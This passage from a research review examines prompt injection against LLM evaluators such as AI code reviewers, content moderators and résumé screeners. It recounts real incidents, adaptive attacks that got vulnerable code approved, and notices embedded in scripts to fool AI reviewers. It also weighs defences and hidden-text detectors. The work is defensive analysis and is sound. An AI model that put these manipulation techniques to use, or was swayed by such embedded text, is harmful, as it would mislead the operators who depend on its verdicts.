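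All of its successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through the fallback system. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A filter meant to prevent cybersecurity misuse sent about 64% of requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the figures imply that nearly nine in ten of those attacks succeeded. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

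## Code review and content moderation

Mu and colleagues write in their abstract that "defenses may exist for mature domains such as code review" but are often absent in résumé screening and peer review. Later in the paper they write, without the hedge, that code review and similar domains "have established defenses". They cite no source for either statement and did not test it. Their reference list has only two works on code review, a study of how well language models review code and a product page for Anthropic's Claude Code, and these show only that people use such tools.

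The claim is worth testing, because if it is true, employers and journals could copy methods that already work.

### How an AI reviewer receives a code change

Contributors propose changes to a shared codebase in pull requests, which contain the lines to add or remove, a title and a description. Maintainers decide whether to merge the change. An AI reviewer reads the request and posts comments or a recommendation. The reviewer is therefore the evaluator, the contributor is the submitter and the maintainers are the operator. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that one in seven pull requests involved an AI review by late 2025.

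The input to code review tools has the same weakness as a résumé screener's. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, Copilot code review combines the changed code, the title and description, and any instructions from the maintainers into one prompt. Many review tools can also act on what they read. They run on the project's own servers, where they may edit files or have access to passwords. According to Microsoft (2026), several vendors share the resulting pattern, in which text from untrusted users goes into the prompt and the surrounding software acts on the model's output.

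### What the makers say about untrusted contributions

Anthropic advertises a security review action that automatically analyses every new pull request, but warns in the documentation that the action is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should be used only on trusted pull requests. It recommends a setting that stops the action from running on an outsider's contribution until a maintainer has looked at it. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a person has to check the riskiest contributions before the automatic check can start.

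GitHub's most detailed protections are for Copilot cloud agent, which writes code. GitHub lets only people with write access to the project give the agent tasks, and never shows it comments from anyone else. It removes hidden characters and invisible markup comments from the agent's input, restricts its internet access, and lets it change only one branch (a separate working copy of the code). A person has to review and merge the result, and whoever assigned the task can't approve it.

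The *Application card* lists safety measures for the cloud agent and four other products but none for Copilot code review. GitHub may protect the reviewer in ways the card does not list. It advises customers to use the reviewer alongside careful human review, never as a replacement. Even so, GitHub counts the reviewer as a safeguard for the cloud agent, which requests a review of the code it writes.

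GitHub's bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, makes a similar distinction. It does not pay for a report showing only that untrusted text influenced Copilot's output. The researcher must show a concrete security impact, such as access to another project's data or an action taken without the required confirmation. On a plain reading, a pull request description that caused Copilot to write a favourable review would not qualify. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, defines vulnerabilities in its own AI products similarly.

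### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the security researcher Omer Mayraz found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code. According to BeyondMachines, injected text could control the assistant's answers and make it leak private code and passwords. The attack also relied on a weakness in the browser rules that limit where a page can send data.

A real attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, followed in February 2026. Cline's makers had been using Anthropic's Claude Code action to sort problem reports from users. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers put an injection in the title of one report, stole a token for publishing software and released an unauthorised version of Cline. The attack was possible only because the sorting tool read text from strangers and had broad permissions.

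Two months later, the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed an attack that used GitHub comments. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* names the affected tools as Anthropic's security review action, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent. The documentation for Anthropic's tool tells projects to review only trusted pull requests.

The June 2026 flaw was in the Claude Code action and an example configuration that Anthropic supplied with it. The Next Web, in *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, reported that the example allowed anyone to trigger the action. Anthropic's documentation described this setting as risky, but many projects copied the example. The action also posted summaries of its work on a public page, which could expose secrets. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.94. The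 Hacker News advised projects to install the update, give the action only the credentials it needs when it reads untrusted text, and remove any tool that could send data out.

One flaw in the June disclosure let someone alter a trusted user's text after the security check but before the model read it. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a related flaw in a later version, 1.0.185, that let text written after a maintainer's approval reach a run with write access. The action had a cutoff to exclude late additions, but an event from a less privileged user could move that cutoff. Anthropic rated the later flaw high severity.

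In all these cases, the damage came from what the tool could access, and the fixes and advice mostly concern who can trigger it and which secrets it holds. These measures would not stop a contributor from persuading an LLM reviewer to approve bad code.

### Testing the reviewer's verdict

To test whether comments can mislead LLM code reviewers, Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability, and gave them to eight models with accurate, neutral or misleading comments. The misleading comments, which falsely implied that the code was safe, changed detection rates by between −5% and +4%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) also describes leading models as resilient to adversarial comments, although it found that ordinary surrounding text could still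 bias their security verdicts.

Thornton's attacker could not revise the comments after writing them. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested fixed and adaptive attacks on two widely used reviewers, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. In isolated copies of 20 real projects, they submitted changes that undid the projects' fixes for 33 vulnerabilities. When the changes had neutral descriptions, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. CodeRabbit accepted the other three because of a bug in its software, which the team reported.

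Fixed wording improved the attacker's outcome in only one of 264 tests, and that result disappeared when the team repeated the review. It sometimes backfired because the reviewer noticed that the description contradicted the code. But when the team used a language model to adapt the text to each reviewer's feedback, 32 of the 33 changes eventually passed. These approvals were fairly stable, with Claude Code accepting the same text again in 76% of repeat reviews and CodeRabbit in 66%.

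The adaptive attacker could test attacks privately before submitting one, which job applicants usually cannot do. Open-source projects often publish their review settings, so an attacker can rehearse on a private copy, for under $2 per attempt in this study, and submit only the final version. The successful text was also visible and contained arguments about the code, not commands to the model, so a filter for hidden text or known injection phrases would probably have missed it.

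Alexopoulos and colleagues then removed text that the contributor had written. Without the description, the reviewers again rejected 16 of the 32 changes that had passed. They rejected 12 more when the commit message (the contributor's note on the change) and the code comments were also removed. The other four were the ones that had passed with a neutral description, so the defence removed the whole effect of the manipulation.

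Thornton, by contrast, found that stripping comments made weaker models worse at finding vulnerabilities. The two results are compatible because the adapted descriptions had done a great deal of harm, while Thornton's misleading comments did little, so stripping comments mainly removed useful context. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the defence only on malicious changes, so it is unclear how many honest contributions a reviewer would misjudge without the author's explanation.

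The best of Thornton's four defences gave the model the findings of a static analyser, a conventional program that searches code for known types of flaw. Detection rose to 96.9%, and the models found 47% of the vulnerabilities they had previously missed. This probably overstates the benefit, since Thornton had used static analysers to confirm that they could detect every vulnerability in the test set. In real code, the defence would not help the model find flaws that the analyser misses.

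High detection rates can also hide poor judgement. In a separate experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues showed six models individual files, about half of which developers had already repaired. Five of the models flagged at least 88% of the repaired files. Some of those warnings identified other real bugs, but in a sample of 240, about three quarters were false alarms. Even when the models correctly flagged a vulnerable file, 46% to 71% of their explanations pointed to the wrong problem. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, addresses this by crediting a reviewer only if its stated reasons identify the actual exploit. The benchmark's review prompt does not mention security, so it also tests whether models check for security problems without being told to.

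*CyberDual* (2026), a more recent study of AI attackers and AI reviewers, found that GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed. The study suggests adding a reviewer from a second vendor, making the reviewer run the changed code on its own inputs, and verifying every rewritten comment. It did not test these proposals, and nobody has measured how many honest changes a second reviewer would wrongly reject.

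### Classifiers and instruction-following moderators

Content moderation is similar in that someone submits material and wants it to pass. Platforms have long used classifiers trained for a single task. Developers train a model on posts that people have labelled, for example as abusive or acceptable, and the finished classifier returns a probability of each label for a given post. The classifier learns the moderation policy from the training examples, so the operator writes no instructions at run time. If a post contains an instruction to approve it, the classifier scores those words along with the rest.

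A classifier can still be easy to fool. A user can misspell abusive words or surround them with harmless ones, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks also evaded trained injection detectors. But these attacks exploit patterns the classifier has learned, and it processes a plain-language command like any other text.

An instruction-following moderator is a general language model that receives the policy and the post in one prompt. The operator can change the policy by editing a paragraph, without collecting new labels, and can ask the model to explain its decision. But the moderator is vulnerable to the same attacks as a résumé screener, including injected commands and the invented criteria described in *Reasoning Hijacking*.

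### Text aimed at automated screeners

People have already tried indirect prompt injection on working systems. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts that customers had uploaded to run on the company's network, many of them meant to disguise internet traffic. In March 2026, Cloudflare's security team found one with thousands of lines of repeated notices, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was legitimate.

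The team then inserted similar notices into 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, and asked seven models to classify them. With 20 notices per script, none of the three frontier models became less likely to flag the scripts. Results for the four cheaper models varied widely. One model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, while another's rose from 65% to 75%, and to 91% with 1,000 notices. Heavy repetition often exposed the attack. It also caused some frontier models to return garbled text or no verdict, so operators need to ensure that scripts without a verdict do not pass by default.

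Cloudflare also reports that average detection fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when the notices made up less than 1% of a file, and concludes that subtle notices work best. File size may explain much of this drop. The same number of notices makes up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models did badly on large files even without notices, detecting 17.6% of harmful scripts over three megabytes. Among files of similar size, adding 20 notices changed detection by between −7.2 and +4.9 percentage points. Poor detection in large files would also be a problem for anyone using a language model to scan software packages, where a few harmful lines may be surrounded by ordinary code.

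Every script in the test was harmful, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the results do not show how many legitimate scripts each model would have blocked.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments from a script and replacing its variable names with neutral ones before the model reads it, and asking the model about specific kinds of abuse, such as phishing. It also suggests checking any claims that the code is safe against what the code does. Comments are easy to remove because they have no effect when the script runs. A moderation system cannot strip text from a social media post or an advertisement in the same way, because it has to judge all the text.

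In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first sighting of a web page with text intended to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. The sighting confirms that advertisers have the motive and the idea, but one case is not enough to judge how often such text works.

### How mature the defences are

Defences covering an agent's actions can reasonably be called mature. GitHub limits its coding agent's access, filters hidden text and requires a human to merge the agent's changes. Anthropic has patched its GitHub Action, and researchers continue to find and disclose flaws. The repeated timing problems show that this process is far from perfect, but hiring has little like it.

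Most defences for protecting verdicts are still only recommendations. Anthropic leaves it to each project to require approval for outsiders. Alexopoulos and colleagues propose removing the contributor's text, and suggest that in the meantime projects stop running AI security reviews on pull requests from people they do not trust. CodeRabbit has acknowledged their findings and is discussing them internally. Cloudflare also only recommends its measures against misleading comments.

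AI reviewers resist crude manipulation well, but this may be due more to the task than to any defence. Thornton suggests that code review is more robust than peer review because a vulnerability is either in the code or not, so the model can check a false claim against the code. Mu and colleagues' statement that defences "may exist" is therefore fair, but their later reference to "established defenses" is too strong for the kind of decision a résumé screener makes.

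## Why a verdict is harder to protect than an action

The mature defences in code review restrict what a tool can do after it reads untrusted text, but do little to protect the approval or rejection it returns. Research on agents has the same emphasis. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) bases its designs on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The designer lists the dangerous actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and prevents the input from triggering them.

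David C recommends a similar rule, taken from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An applicant may not open other people's files or send email from the employer's account, so a model reading the application shouldn't be able to either. But an applicant also may not set their own score, so the rule would stop the model from scoring the application, which is its task.

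### Why the dependence cannot be removed

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper behind Microsoft's FIDES, give a definition that makes the difference precise. A task *t* is data independent if one sequence of tool calls, ending in one response, would solve it whatever the data turned out to be. Writing ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) for the set of sequences that solve the task when the data are *d*, the condition is

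⋂ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible *d*.

Forwarding the latest three emails to a colleague is data independent, because an agent can do it without reading them. In an assessment, the right verdict depends on the submission. If one applicant deserves a "strong match" and another a "no match", no single verdict is right for both.

A designer can keep résumés away from the main model by sending each one to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and having the main model file the score without reading it. The plan is then the same for every applicant. But the score still depends on the résumé, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could manipulate a quarantined model into writing an empty summary. Where this matters, they suggest a stricter policy that also requires the content used in an action to come from trusted sources. An employer with that policy could never record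 a score, because every score derives from an applicant's text.

An operator can restrict the kind of influence a submission has. In *Can AI Judge You?*, an audit of hiring evaluators, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) distinguish interpreting evidence from changing a rule. Deciding that an unusual career meets a requirement is interpretation, and the résumé should affect it. Waiving the requirement changes a rule, which the candidate has no authority to do.

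### What defences for agents leave out

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* uses a threat model that it calls standard in the field. Its security goals cover the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of data the agent can reach, but not the accuracy of an answer.

CaMeL has the same limit because it protects the plan but not the content that passes through it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's designers, acknowledge this with the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in a calendar entry could still change the text of that email. A screener built this way would reliably save a score in the right place, but the applicant could still manipulate the score.

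*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether outside text caused an agent's action. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard reruns that step on a version of the outside material with its power to give commands weakened. If the call disappears, the material probably prompted it, and AttriGuard blocks the call. With Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model, adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time, against 29.5% or more for the other defences in the same test. But the paper explicitly excludes attacks that change only the text an agent produces, such as a biased paper review, from what the defence aims to stop.

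In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it is not. The page is therefore supposed to influence who gets the email. If an attacker tries to make the agent email Carol, a defence can look for that because the user never authorised it. This check doesn't help when the attacker only wants the agent to choose Alice over Bob, since the user has allowed either choice. An applicant who wants a screening system to return "strong match" is also seeking an outcome the user has already allowed.

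An operator could adapt AttriGuard's test by scoring each résumé twice, once with anything resembling a command removed, and investigating large differences between the scores. This might catch injected instructions, but it would miss a hidden list of skills, which would remain in both versions.

### A screener that can only return a number

Suppose an employer uses an LLM to score 200 résumés and interviews the ten applicants with the highest scores. The model reads one résumé at a time and can return only a whole number from 0 to 100. It has no tools, so no résumé can make it leak a file or send an email. One applicant, whose résumé would fairly score 50, inserts text that makes the model return 95. The applicant who would have come tenth, with 84, drops to eleventh and gets no interview. The attacker gets an interview, which is all they wanted, without the model breaking any restriction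 on its actions.

Routine checks would not help much. A format check accepts a score of 95, because an outstanding applicant could earn it. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and may leave failures behind, but this screener makes no tool calls, and the applicant may submit only once.

The screener also complies with Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which allows an unsupervised agent to do at most two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. Meta warns that the rule is not sufficient against "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. That ranking makes sense for an assistant with access to someone's inbox, but not for an evaluator, whose response is what the operator wanted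 the model for.

If software automatically rejects everyone below tenth place, the system arguably does change things, and Meta's remedy would be human approval. But approval is a weaker check here. A user can spot a suspicious draft email to a stranger, but a recruiter has to reread the résumé to check a score of 95, which is the work the screener was meant to save.

Shrinking the output further does not protect the verdict either. FIDES ranks output types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers up to free text. A policy can let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted document, because the document's influence is then limited to one bit, which is too little to convey a command. A score from 0 to 100 carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, and a choice between "shortlist" and "reject" carries one, but that one bit is enough to determine the applicant's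 outcome.

### The résumé case in *Design Patterns*

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their designs to résumé screening. They start with a naive system in which one model reads the employer's question, the job requirements and all the résumés together, so an applicant can insert text to promote their own résumé or discredit others. They then offer three alternatives.

The simplest defence keeps the language model away from the résumés. It turns the job requirements into search queries, and a retrieval system returns the most similar résumés. An inserted command does nothing because no language model reads it. But if the employer also wants a summary of the best candidates, the model has to read their résumés, and the risk returns. An applicant can get into that group by matching their résumé to the public job advertisement.

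In a more flexible design, one model writes the ranking criteria, and each résumé then goes to its own isolated model, which either fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, or scores the résumé against the criteria. A final step combines the results and returns the top candidates.

The last design is for summaries. A privileged model writes a template from the job advertisement, with gaps for values such as the difference in experience between two candidates. Isolated models read the résumés and supply the values. An injection cannot reach the privileged model, but it can still cause an isolated model to report too many years of experience.

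Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe both ranking designs as robust to prompt injection, but concede that malicious résumés "can still boost their ranking". They point out that an applicant could achieve the same by sending a good-looking résumé. This reply is reasonable if the résumé's claims are visible, but an applicant who hides them gets the higher ranking without giving a recruiter anything to question. The analysis is theoretical and includes no experiments on the designs.

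### What narrower designs gain

The applicant with the fair score of 50 could instead be screened by a model that only extracts fields, with ordinary software awarding the points. The software gives 10 points for each year of experience up to five years, 20 for a relevant degree and 10 for each of three required skills. The applicant has three years of experience, no degree and two of the skills. No field can hold a demand for a 95, and a note claiming that the employer has relaxed the requirements cannot change the points. Without a false degree, the applicant can reach 80 at most, so beating 84 takes a false degree and at least one other false entry, each of which a recruiter can look for on the page.

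If *h* is the extraction and *g* the scoring software, the verdict is

*v* = *g*(*c*, *h*(*s*))

and the submission *s* can affect it only through the extracted fields. This makes manipulation harder and easier to trace, but an injection that controlled every field could still produce a score of 100.

An operator can also ask about each criterion in a separate run. A single wrong answer would then add at most 20 points to this applicant's score. The gain is uncertain, because the same inserted text may mislead the model in every run. Giving each run only the relevant passage, such as the education section for the question about degrees, should help, though this is inferred from the design rather than measured. Individual judgements are also unreliable without an attack. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from résumés and asked four models to check for each one, the worst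 model detected 26% of the missing qualifications and the best detected 87%.

Assessing each submission separately stops one applicant's text from lowering another's score, but the text can still lower the other applicant's rank. Someone who scores 84 still comes eleventh if another applicant gets a false 95. The operator also gives up direct comparison, though this may be a small loss because Roy and colleagues found that side-by-side choices depended on the order of the résumés.

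Separate assessment is more effective when many people write about the same thing. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested a shopping agent that uses product reviews. A quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent that makes the purchase sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. If five reviews have support scores of 2, 6, 7, 7 and 8, and an attacker raises the 2 to 10, the median is still 7. Résumé screening can't use this protection because each résumé has only one author.

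Unlike the other designs, checking claims against outside records can expose a false statement however it got into the file. An employer can ask a university to confirm a degree or look up a professional licence. If the employer checks the top ten before sending invitations and finds that a degree does not exist, the applicant with 84 regains the place. A check just before the job offer would come too late for that person. Records cover only some of what an employer wants to know, and give little evidence of how well someone did a job.

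### False evidence passes through

The main objection to these designs is that they mostly defend against instructions, while few of the hidden insertions Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés contained any. Suppose an applicant hides a false degree and two extra years of experience in white text. The extraction model copies both into the correct fields, as it should with any degree or job it finds. Asking about the degree separately gives the same false answer, and isolating the résumé makes no difference. In the retrieval design, hidden words copied from the job advertisement could directly raise the similarity the ranking depends on.

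Jacob and colleagues accept that their method does not prevent misinformation or deception, which they consider arguably distinct from prompt injection. The distinction holds if prompt injection includes only commands, but an employer still has to remove hidden text or verify an applicant's claims.

The system has to remove hidden text before extraction, because a field such as "degree: yes" does not show where in the file the degree appeared. Alternatively, it can store the location of the supporting passage with each field, so that a recruiter who checks a field taken from hidden text finds a blank space. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest such attribution for the summary design. In a related case about product reviews, they warn that it takes up the user's time and may not explain why the system passed over the alternatives, which in hiring would be the honest applicants.

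### What a fixed format leaves out

The other objection is that employers bought language models to read text that does not fit a form. Candidates describe similar experience in different words, and Roy and colleagues see a tension between the flexibility that makes a model useful for reading them and the control an organisation needs over the model's judgements.

Jacob and colleagues measured how much the defence reduced the performance of three agents. The defended versions could pass only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to the model that took the actions.

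| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not reduce performance where the agent needed only ratings or meeting times, but it reduced the number of successful bug fixes by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this loss to the importance of the written description in a bug report. They also needed considerable testing to find a suitable format for the bug reports. All the attacks were commands, so the zero attack success rates do not show how the agents would cope with false ratings or misleading reports.

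How much an evaluator would lose by reading only fixed fields probably depends on the task. Job requirements such as a licence, a degree and a minimum number of years of experience fit into fields easily, and for some posts they may be enough for a first pass. A journal can't narrow its reviewer's input as much. Software can record a paper's sample size and whether the data are public, but judging whether the argument holds means reading the authors' prose.

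## Finding hidden text in submitted documents

Isolating submissions and restricting the evaluator's output both leave hidden false claims in place. An operator can check for them earlier by comparing the text visible on the page with the text that software extracts from the file. The largest test of this approach on real submissions is the hireEZ study. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for résumés and used one to estimate how common hidden insertions are. hireEZ has since added both detectors to its production systems.

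The study used two collections of résumés, from which hireEZ had removed names and contact details. The matching collection has 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's applicant-matching product, dated July 2024 to November 2025. The employer collection has 113,405 résumés from applicant tracking systems, which employers use to store applications, and covers July 2019 to December 2025.

### Two detectors for résumés

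The Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD) starts with rules about how a PDF draws its text. For each piece of text, it measures character size and colour contrast with the background. It also renders that part of the page and measures how much the pixels vary and how much ink is visible. Because these last two checks use the rendered page, they can catch text that is invisible for reasons other than size or colour.

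The rules find suspicious excerpts in about 2% of résumés. HCD passes those excerpts to a language model, which classifies each one as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident of formatting. HCD flags the résumé if at least one excerpt is classified as manipulative. It also reports where the excerpt is, so a person can check it without searching the whole file.

The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) turns each page into an image, extracts the text separately, and gives both to a vision-language model. The model lists any extracted text that it cannot find in the images and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. VDA has no rules about text size or colour.

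In an experiment in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), tools that took text from the PDF's source passed on hidden prompts as ordinary text. Optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the words in a picture of the page, did not pick them up. Comparing the two outputs can therefore reveal hidden text without a separate rule for each way of hiding it.

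In a long document, VDA may overlook a hidden passage or report that visible text is hidden, because the model has to compare a lot of text with a lot of images. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time, which would shorten each comparison but could require more calls to the model.

### How accurate the detectors are

Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on the matching collection, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. VDA timed out on many files, mainly unusually long ones, so only 62,029 résumés (about three quarters of the collection) had results from both detectors. The researchers then checked some résumés from each group by hand. They counted a résumé as manipulated if the text was really in the file, was hard or impossible to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

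| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

If the sampled rates hold for each whole group, about 683 of the 793 résumés HCD flagged were manipulated, a precision of 86.1%, as were about 558 of the 602 that VDA flagged, a precision of 92.7%. HCD's false positives were mostly caused by innocent formatting, while VDA's were often caused by the model wrongly describing visible text as hidden.

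Recall is much less certain. Together the detectors found an estimated 724 manipulated résumés, of which HCD caught 94% and VDA 77%, but these percentages exclude any résumés that both missed. The researchers found no hidden insertions in a sample of 100 files that neither detector had flagged, but that result is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 3% among all unflagged files. A 3% rate would mean roughly 1,800 missed résumés, more than twice as many as the detectors found.

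HCD took an average of 1.35 seconds and $0.0001 per résumé, compared with 24.82 seconds and $0.0134 for VDA. For 200,000 résumés, that comes to about 75 hours and $20 for HCD, and 1,380 hours and $2,680 for VDA. Zhang and colleagues therefore used HCD for the full study. The price difference matters less to a single employer, who could run VDA on 500 applications for about $7.

An operator could also run HCD on every file and VDA only on those that HCD flags. In this sample, both would have flagged 517 résumés, and a person could have checked the 276 that only HCD flagged. This approach would have missed the 41 manipulated résumés that only VDA caught.

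### The base-rate problem

Few résumés are manipulated, so even a small error rate on honest ones can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated. The detectors were PromptGuard and Data Sentinel, which Nasr and colleagues also tested, and PromptArmor, which uses a reasoning model to check whether a text contains an injection. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

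| Detector | Recall | Precision | Manipulated résumés found | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7% | 58.3% | 7 | 12 |
| PromptGuard | 5% | 45.5% | 5 | 11 |
| Data Sentinel | 87% | 0.9% | 87 | about 9,700 |

Data Sentinel flagged 87 of the 100 manipulated résumés, a recall of 87%, but it also flagged about 9,600 of the 9,900 honest ones. A recruiter would have to open nearly all the résumés to find those 87. Its precision was about 0.9%, slightly worse than the 1% expected from flagging résumés at random.

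More generally, let *π* be the share of résumés that are manipulated, *r* the detector's recall, and *f* the share of honest résumés that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

If 1% of résumés are manipulated (*π*) and a detector catches 87% of them (*r*) while wrongly flagging 1% of honest résumés, its precision would be only 47%. In 10,000 résumés, it would flag 87 manipulated ones and 99 honest ones. To reach a precision of 90% with the same *π* and *r*, it could wrongly flag at most about one honest résumé in 1,000.

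HCD wrongly flagged about 0.18% of honest résumés in the validation sample, which is why its precision was so much higher. But precision also depends on how common manipulation is. If only one résumé in 1,000 were manipulated, HCD's precision would be about a third at the same error rates.

Zhang and colleagues chose manipulated résumés that both of their own detectors, HCD and VDA, had flagged, and honest ones that neither had, so both would have scored perfectly on these 10,000 files by construction. The comparison therefore does not test HCD or VDA, but it does show that the general-purpose detectors were poor at finding the kind of hidden text that those two can find.

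### Why detectors built for commands miss most of it

PromptArmor and PromptGuard missed at least 93% of the manipulated résumés because they look for commands, and most hidden insertions in résumés contain none. The test files came from the matching collection, where 90.5% of flagged résumés had only data injection. If the test files had a similar mix, a detector that found every command but no data injection would have caught about 10% of the manipulated résumés. Résumés are also long compared with the inserted text, which makes even commands harder for a general-purpose detector to find.

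Detectors that read only text can do well when the operator wants to find only commands. In *RAPIDS*, Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026) describe a detector developed at Indeed. They collected 737 real insertions, wrote about 40 more, and used a language model to expand these into 10,000 examples. They then trained a small model on résumés containing the examples. This model reads every résumé and passes suspicious ones to a larger model, which makes the final decision.

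Augey and colleagues tested RAPIDS on 1,945 real résumés, 168 of which contained injected commands. It caught 165 of them, a recall of 98%, and wrongly flagged three to five honest résumés depending on the settings of the larger model, for a precision of 97% to 98%. Among the general-purpose small models tested, the one with the highest recall caught 67% of the résumés with injected commands, with a precision of 22%. RAPIDS is fast, with an expected time of 115 to 171 milliseconds per résumé, because its small model settles more than 96% of honest cases by itself.

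The team deliberately included far more manipulated résumés in the test than Indeed normally receives. They estimate that at least 0.01% of Indeed's résumés contain an injected command. At 0.01%, RAPIDS would find about 98 of the 100 manipulated résumés in a million. If it wrongly flagged three in every 1,777 honest résumés, as it did in the test, it would also flag about 1,700 honest applicants. The 1,700 figure is extrapolated from only three errors, and the honest résumés in the test may have been unusually suspicious because the team gathered the set through a system that flags possible injections. Even so, precision in use could be well below the 98% measured in the test.

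### What the hireEZ résumés contained

HCD flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 résumés, or about 1% (1.19% in the matching collection and 0.91% in the employer collection). Data injection accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching collection and 95.7% in the employer collection. That leaves about 140 résumés with commands, or 0.07% of the total, which is still several times Indeed's minimum estimate. About 60% of the commands combined several techniques, and roughly 28% were simple demands.

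Zhang and colleagues call the 1% figure a conservative lower bound because HCD may have missed some manipulated résumés, but HCD also flagged some honest ones. If its precision was 86.1% throughout, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés were manipulated, or 0.9% of the total. The true figure exceeds 1% only if HCD missed more manipulated résumés than it flagged honest ones. The researchers measured precision only on the matching collection, so the error rate for older résumés in the employer collection is unknown.

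Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that hidden insertions have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but their results show a peak in 2024 followed by a fall.

| Period | Share flagged in the employer collection |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2019 to second half of 2023 | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| First half of 2024 | about 1.2% |
| Second half of 2024 | about 1.2% |
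| Second half of 2025 | 0.67% |

The rate in the matching collection also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise, and that applicants later became more cautious as employers learned to look for it. They did not test either explanation.

Duke University reported in an article on the study that the number of manipulated résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This can be true even though the rate fell, because hireEZ was handling more applications. If the rate fell by a third over that period, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. The increase gives hireEZ's staff more flagged files to deal with, but it is not evidence that applicants were becoming more likely to manipulate their résumés.

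Hidden insertions came from several kinds of applicants. In the matching collection, HCD flagged 1.26% of people whose highest degree was a master's and 1.07% of those whose highest was a bachelor's. The rate for people with PhDs was lower, at 0.56%, but it is based on only seven flagged résumés. Technology had the most cases because it had the most applicants, and its rate was close to average. Zhang and colleagues warn employers not to use these differences to prejudge applicants.

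It is unclear how well the 1% figure applies beyond hireEZ. The Independent reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup detected hidden text in roughly 10% of résumés scanned by its new AI system, and estimated a "single digit percentage" for résumés overall. The hiring platform Greenhouse estimated 1%. These companies have different applicants and may count different things, so the figures do not show which estimate is best.

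The hireEZ study also cannot show whether anyone benefited from a hidden insertion. The résumés came without hiring outcomes, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on working systems because this could have harmed applicants. According to Duke's article, people make the final screening decisions at hireEZ. In the same article, Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, says some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. A flag is therefore evidence about the file but does not establish the applicant's intent, which matters when an employer decides how to treat them.

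### Detectors for papers and forms

A detector that looks only for suspicious wording would wrongly flag research papers that discuss prompt injection and quote examples in visible text. To address this, *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) flags only text that is both suspicious and hidden.

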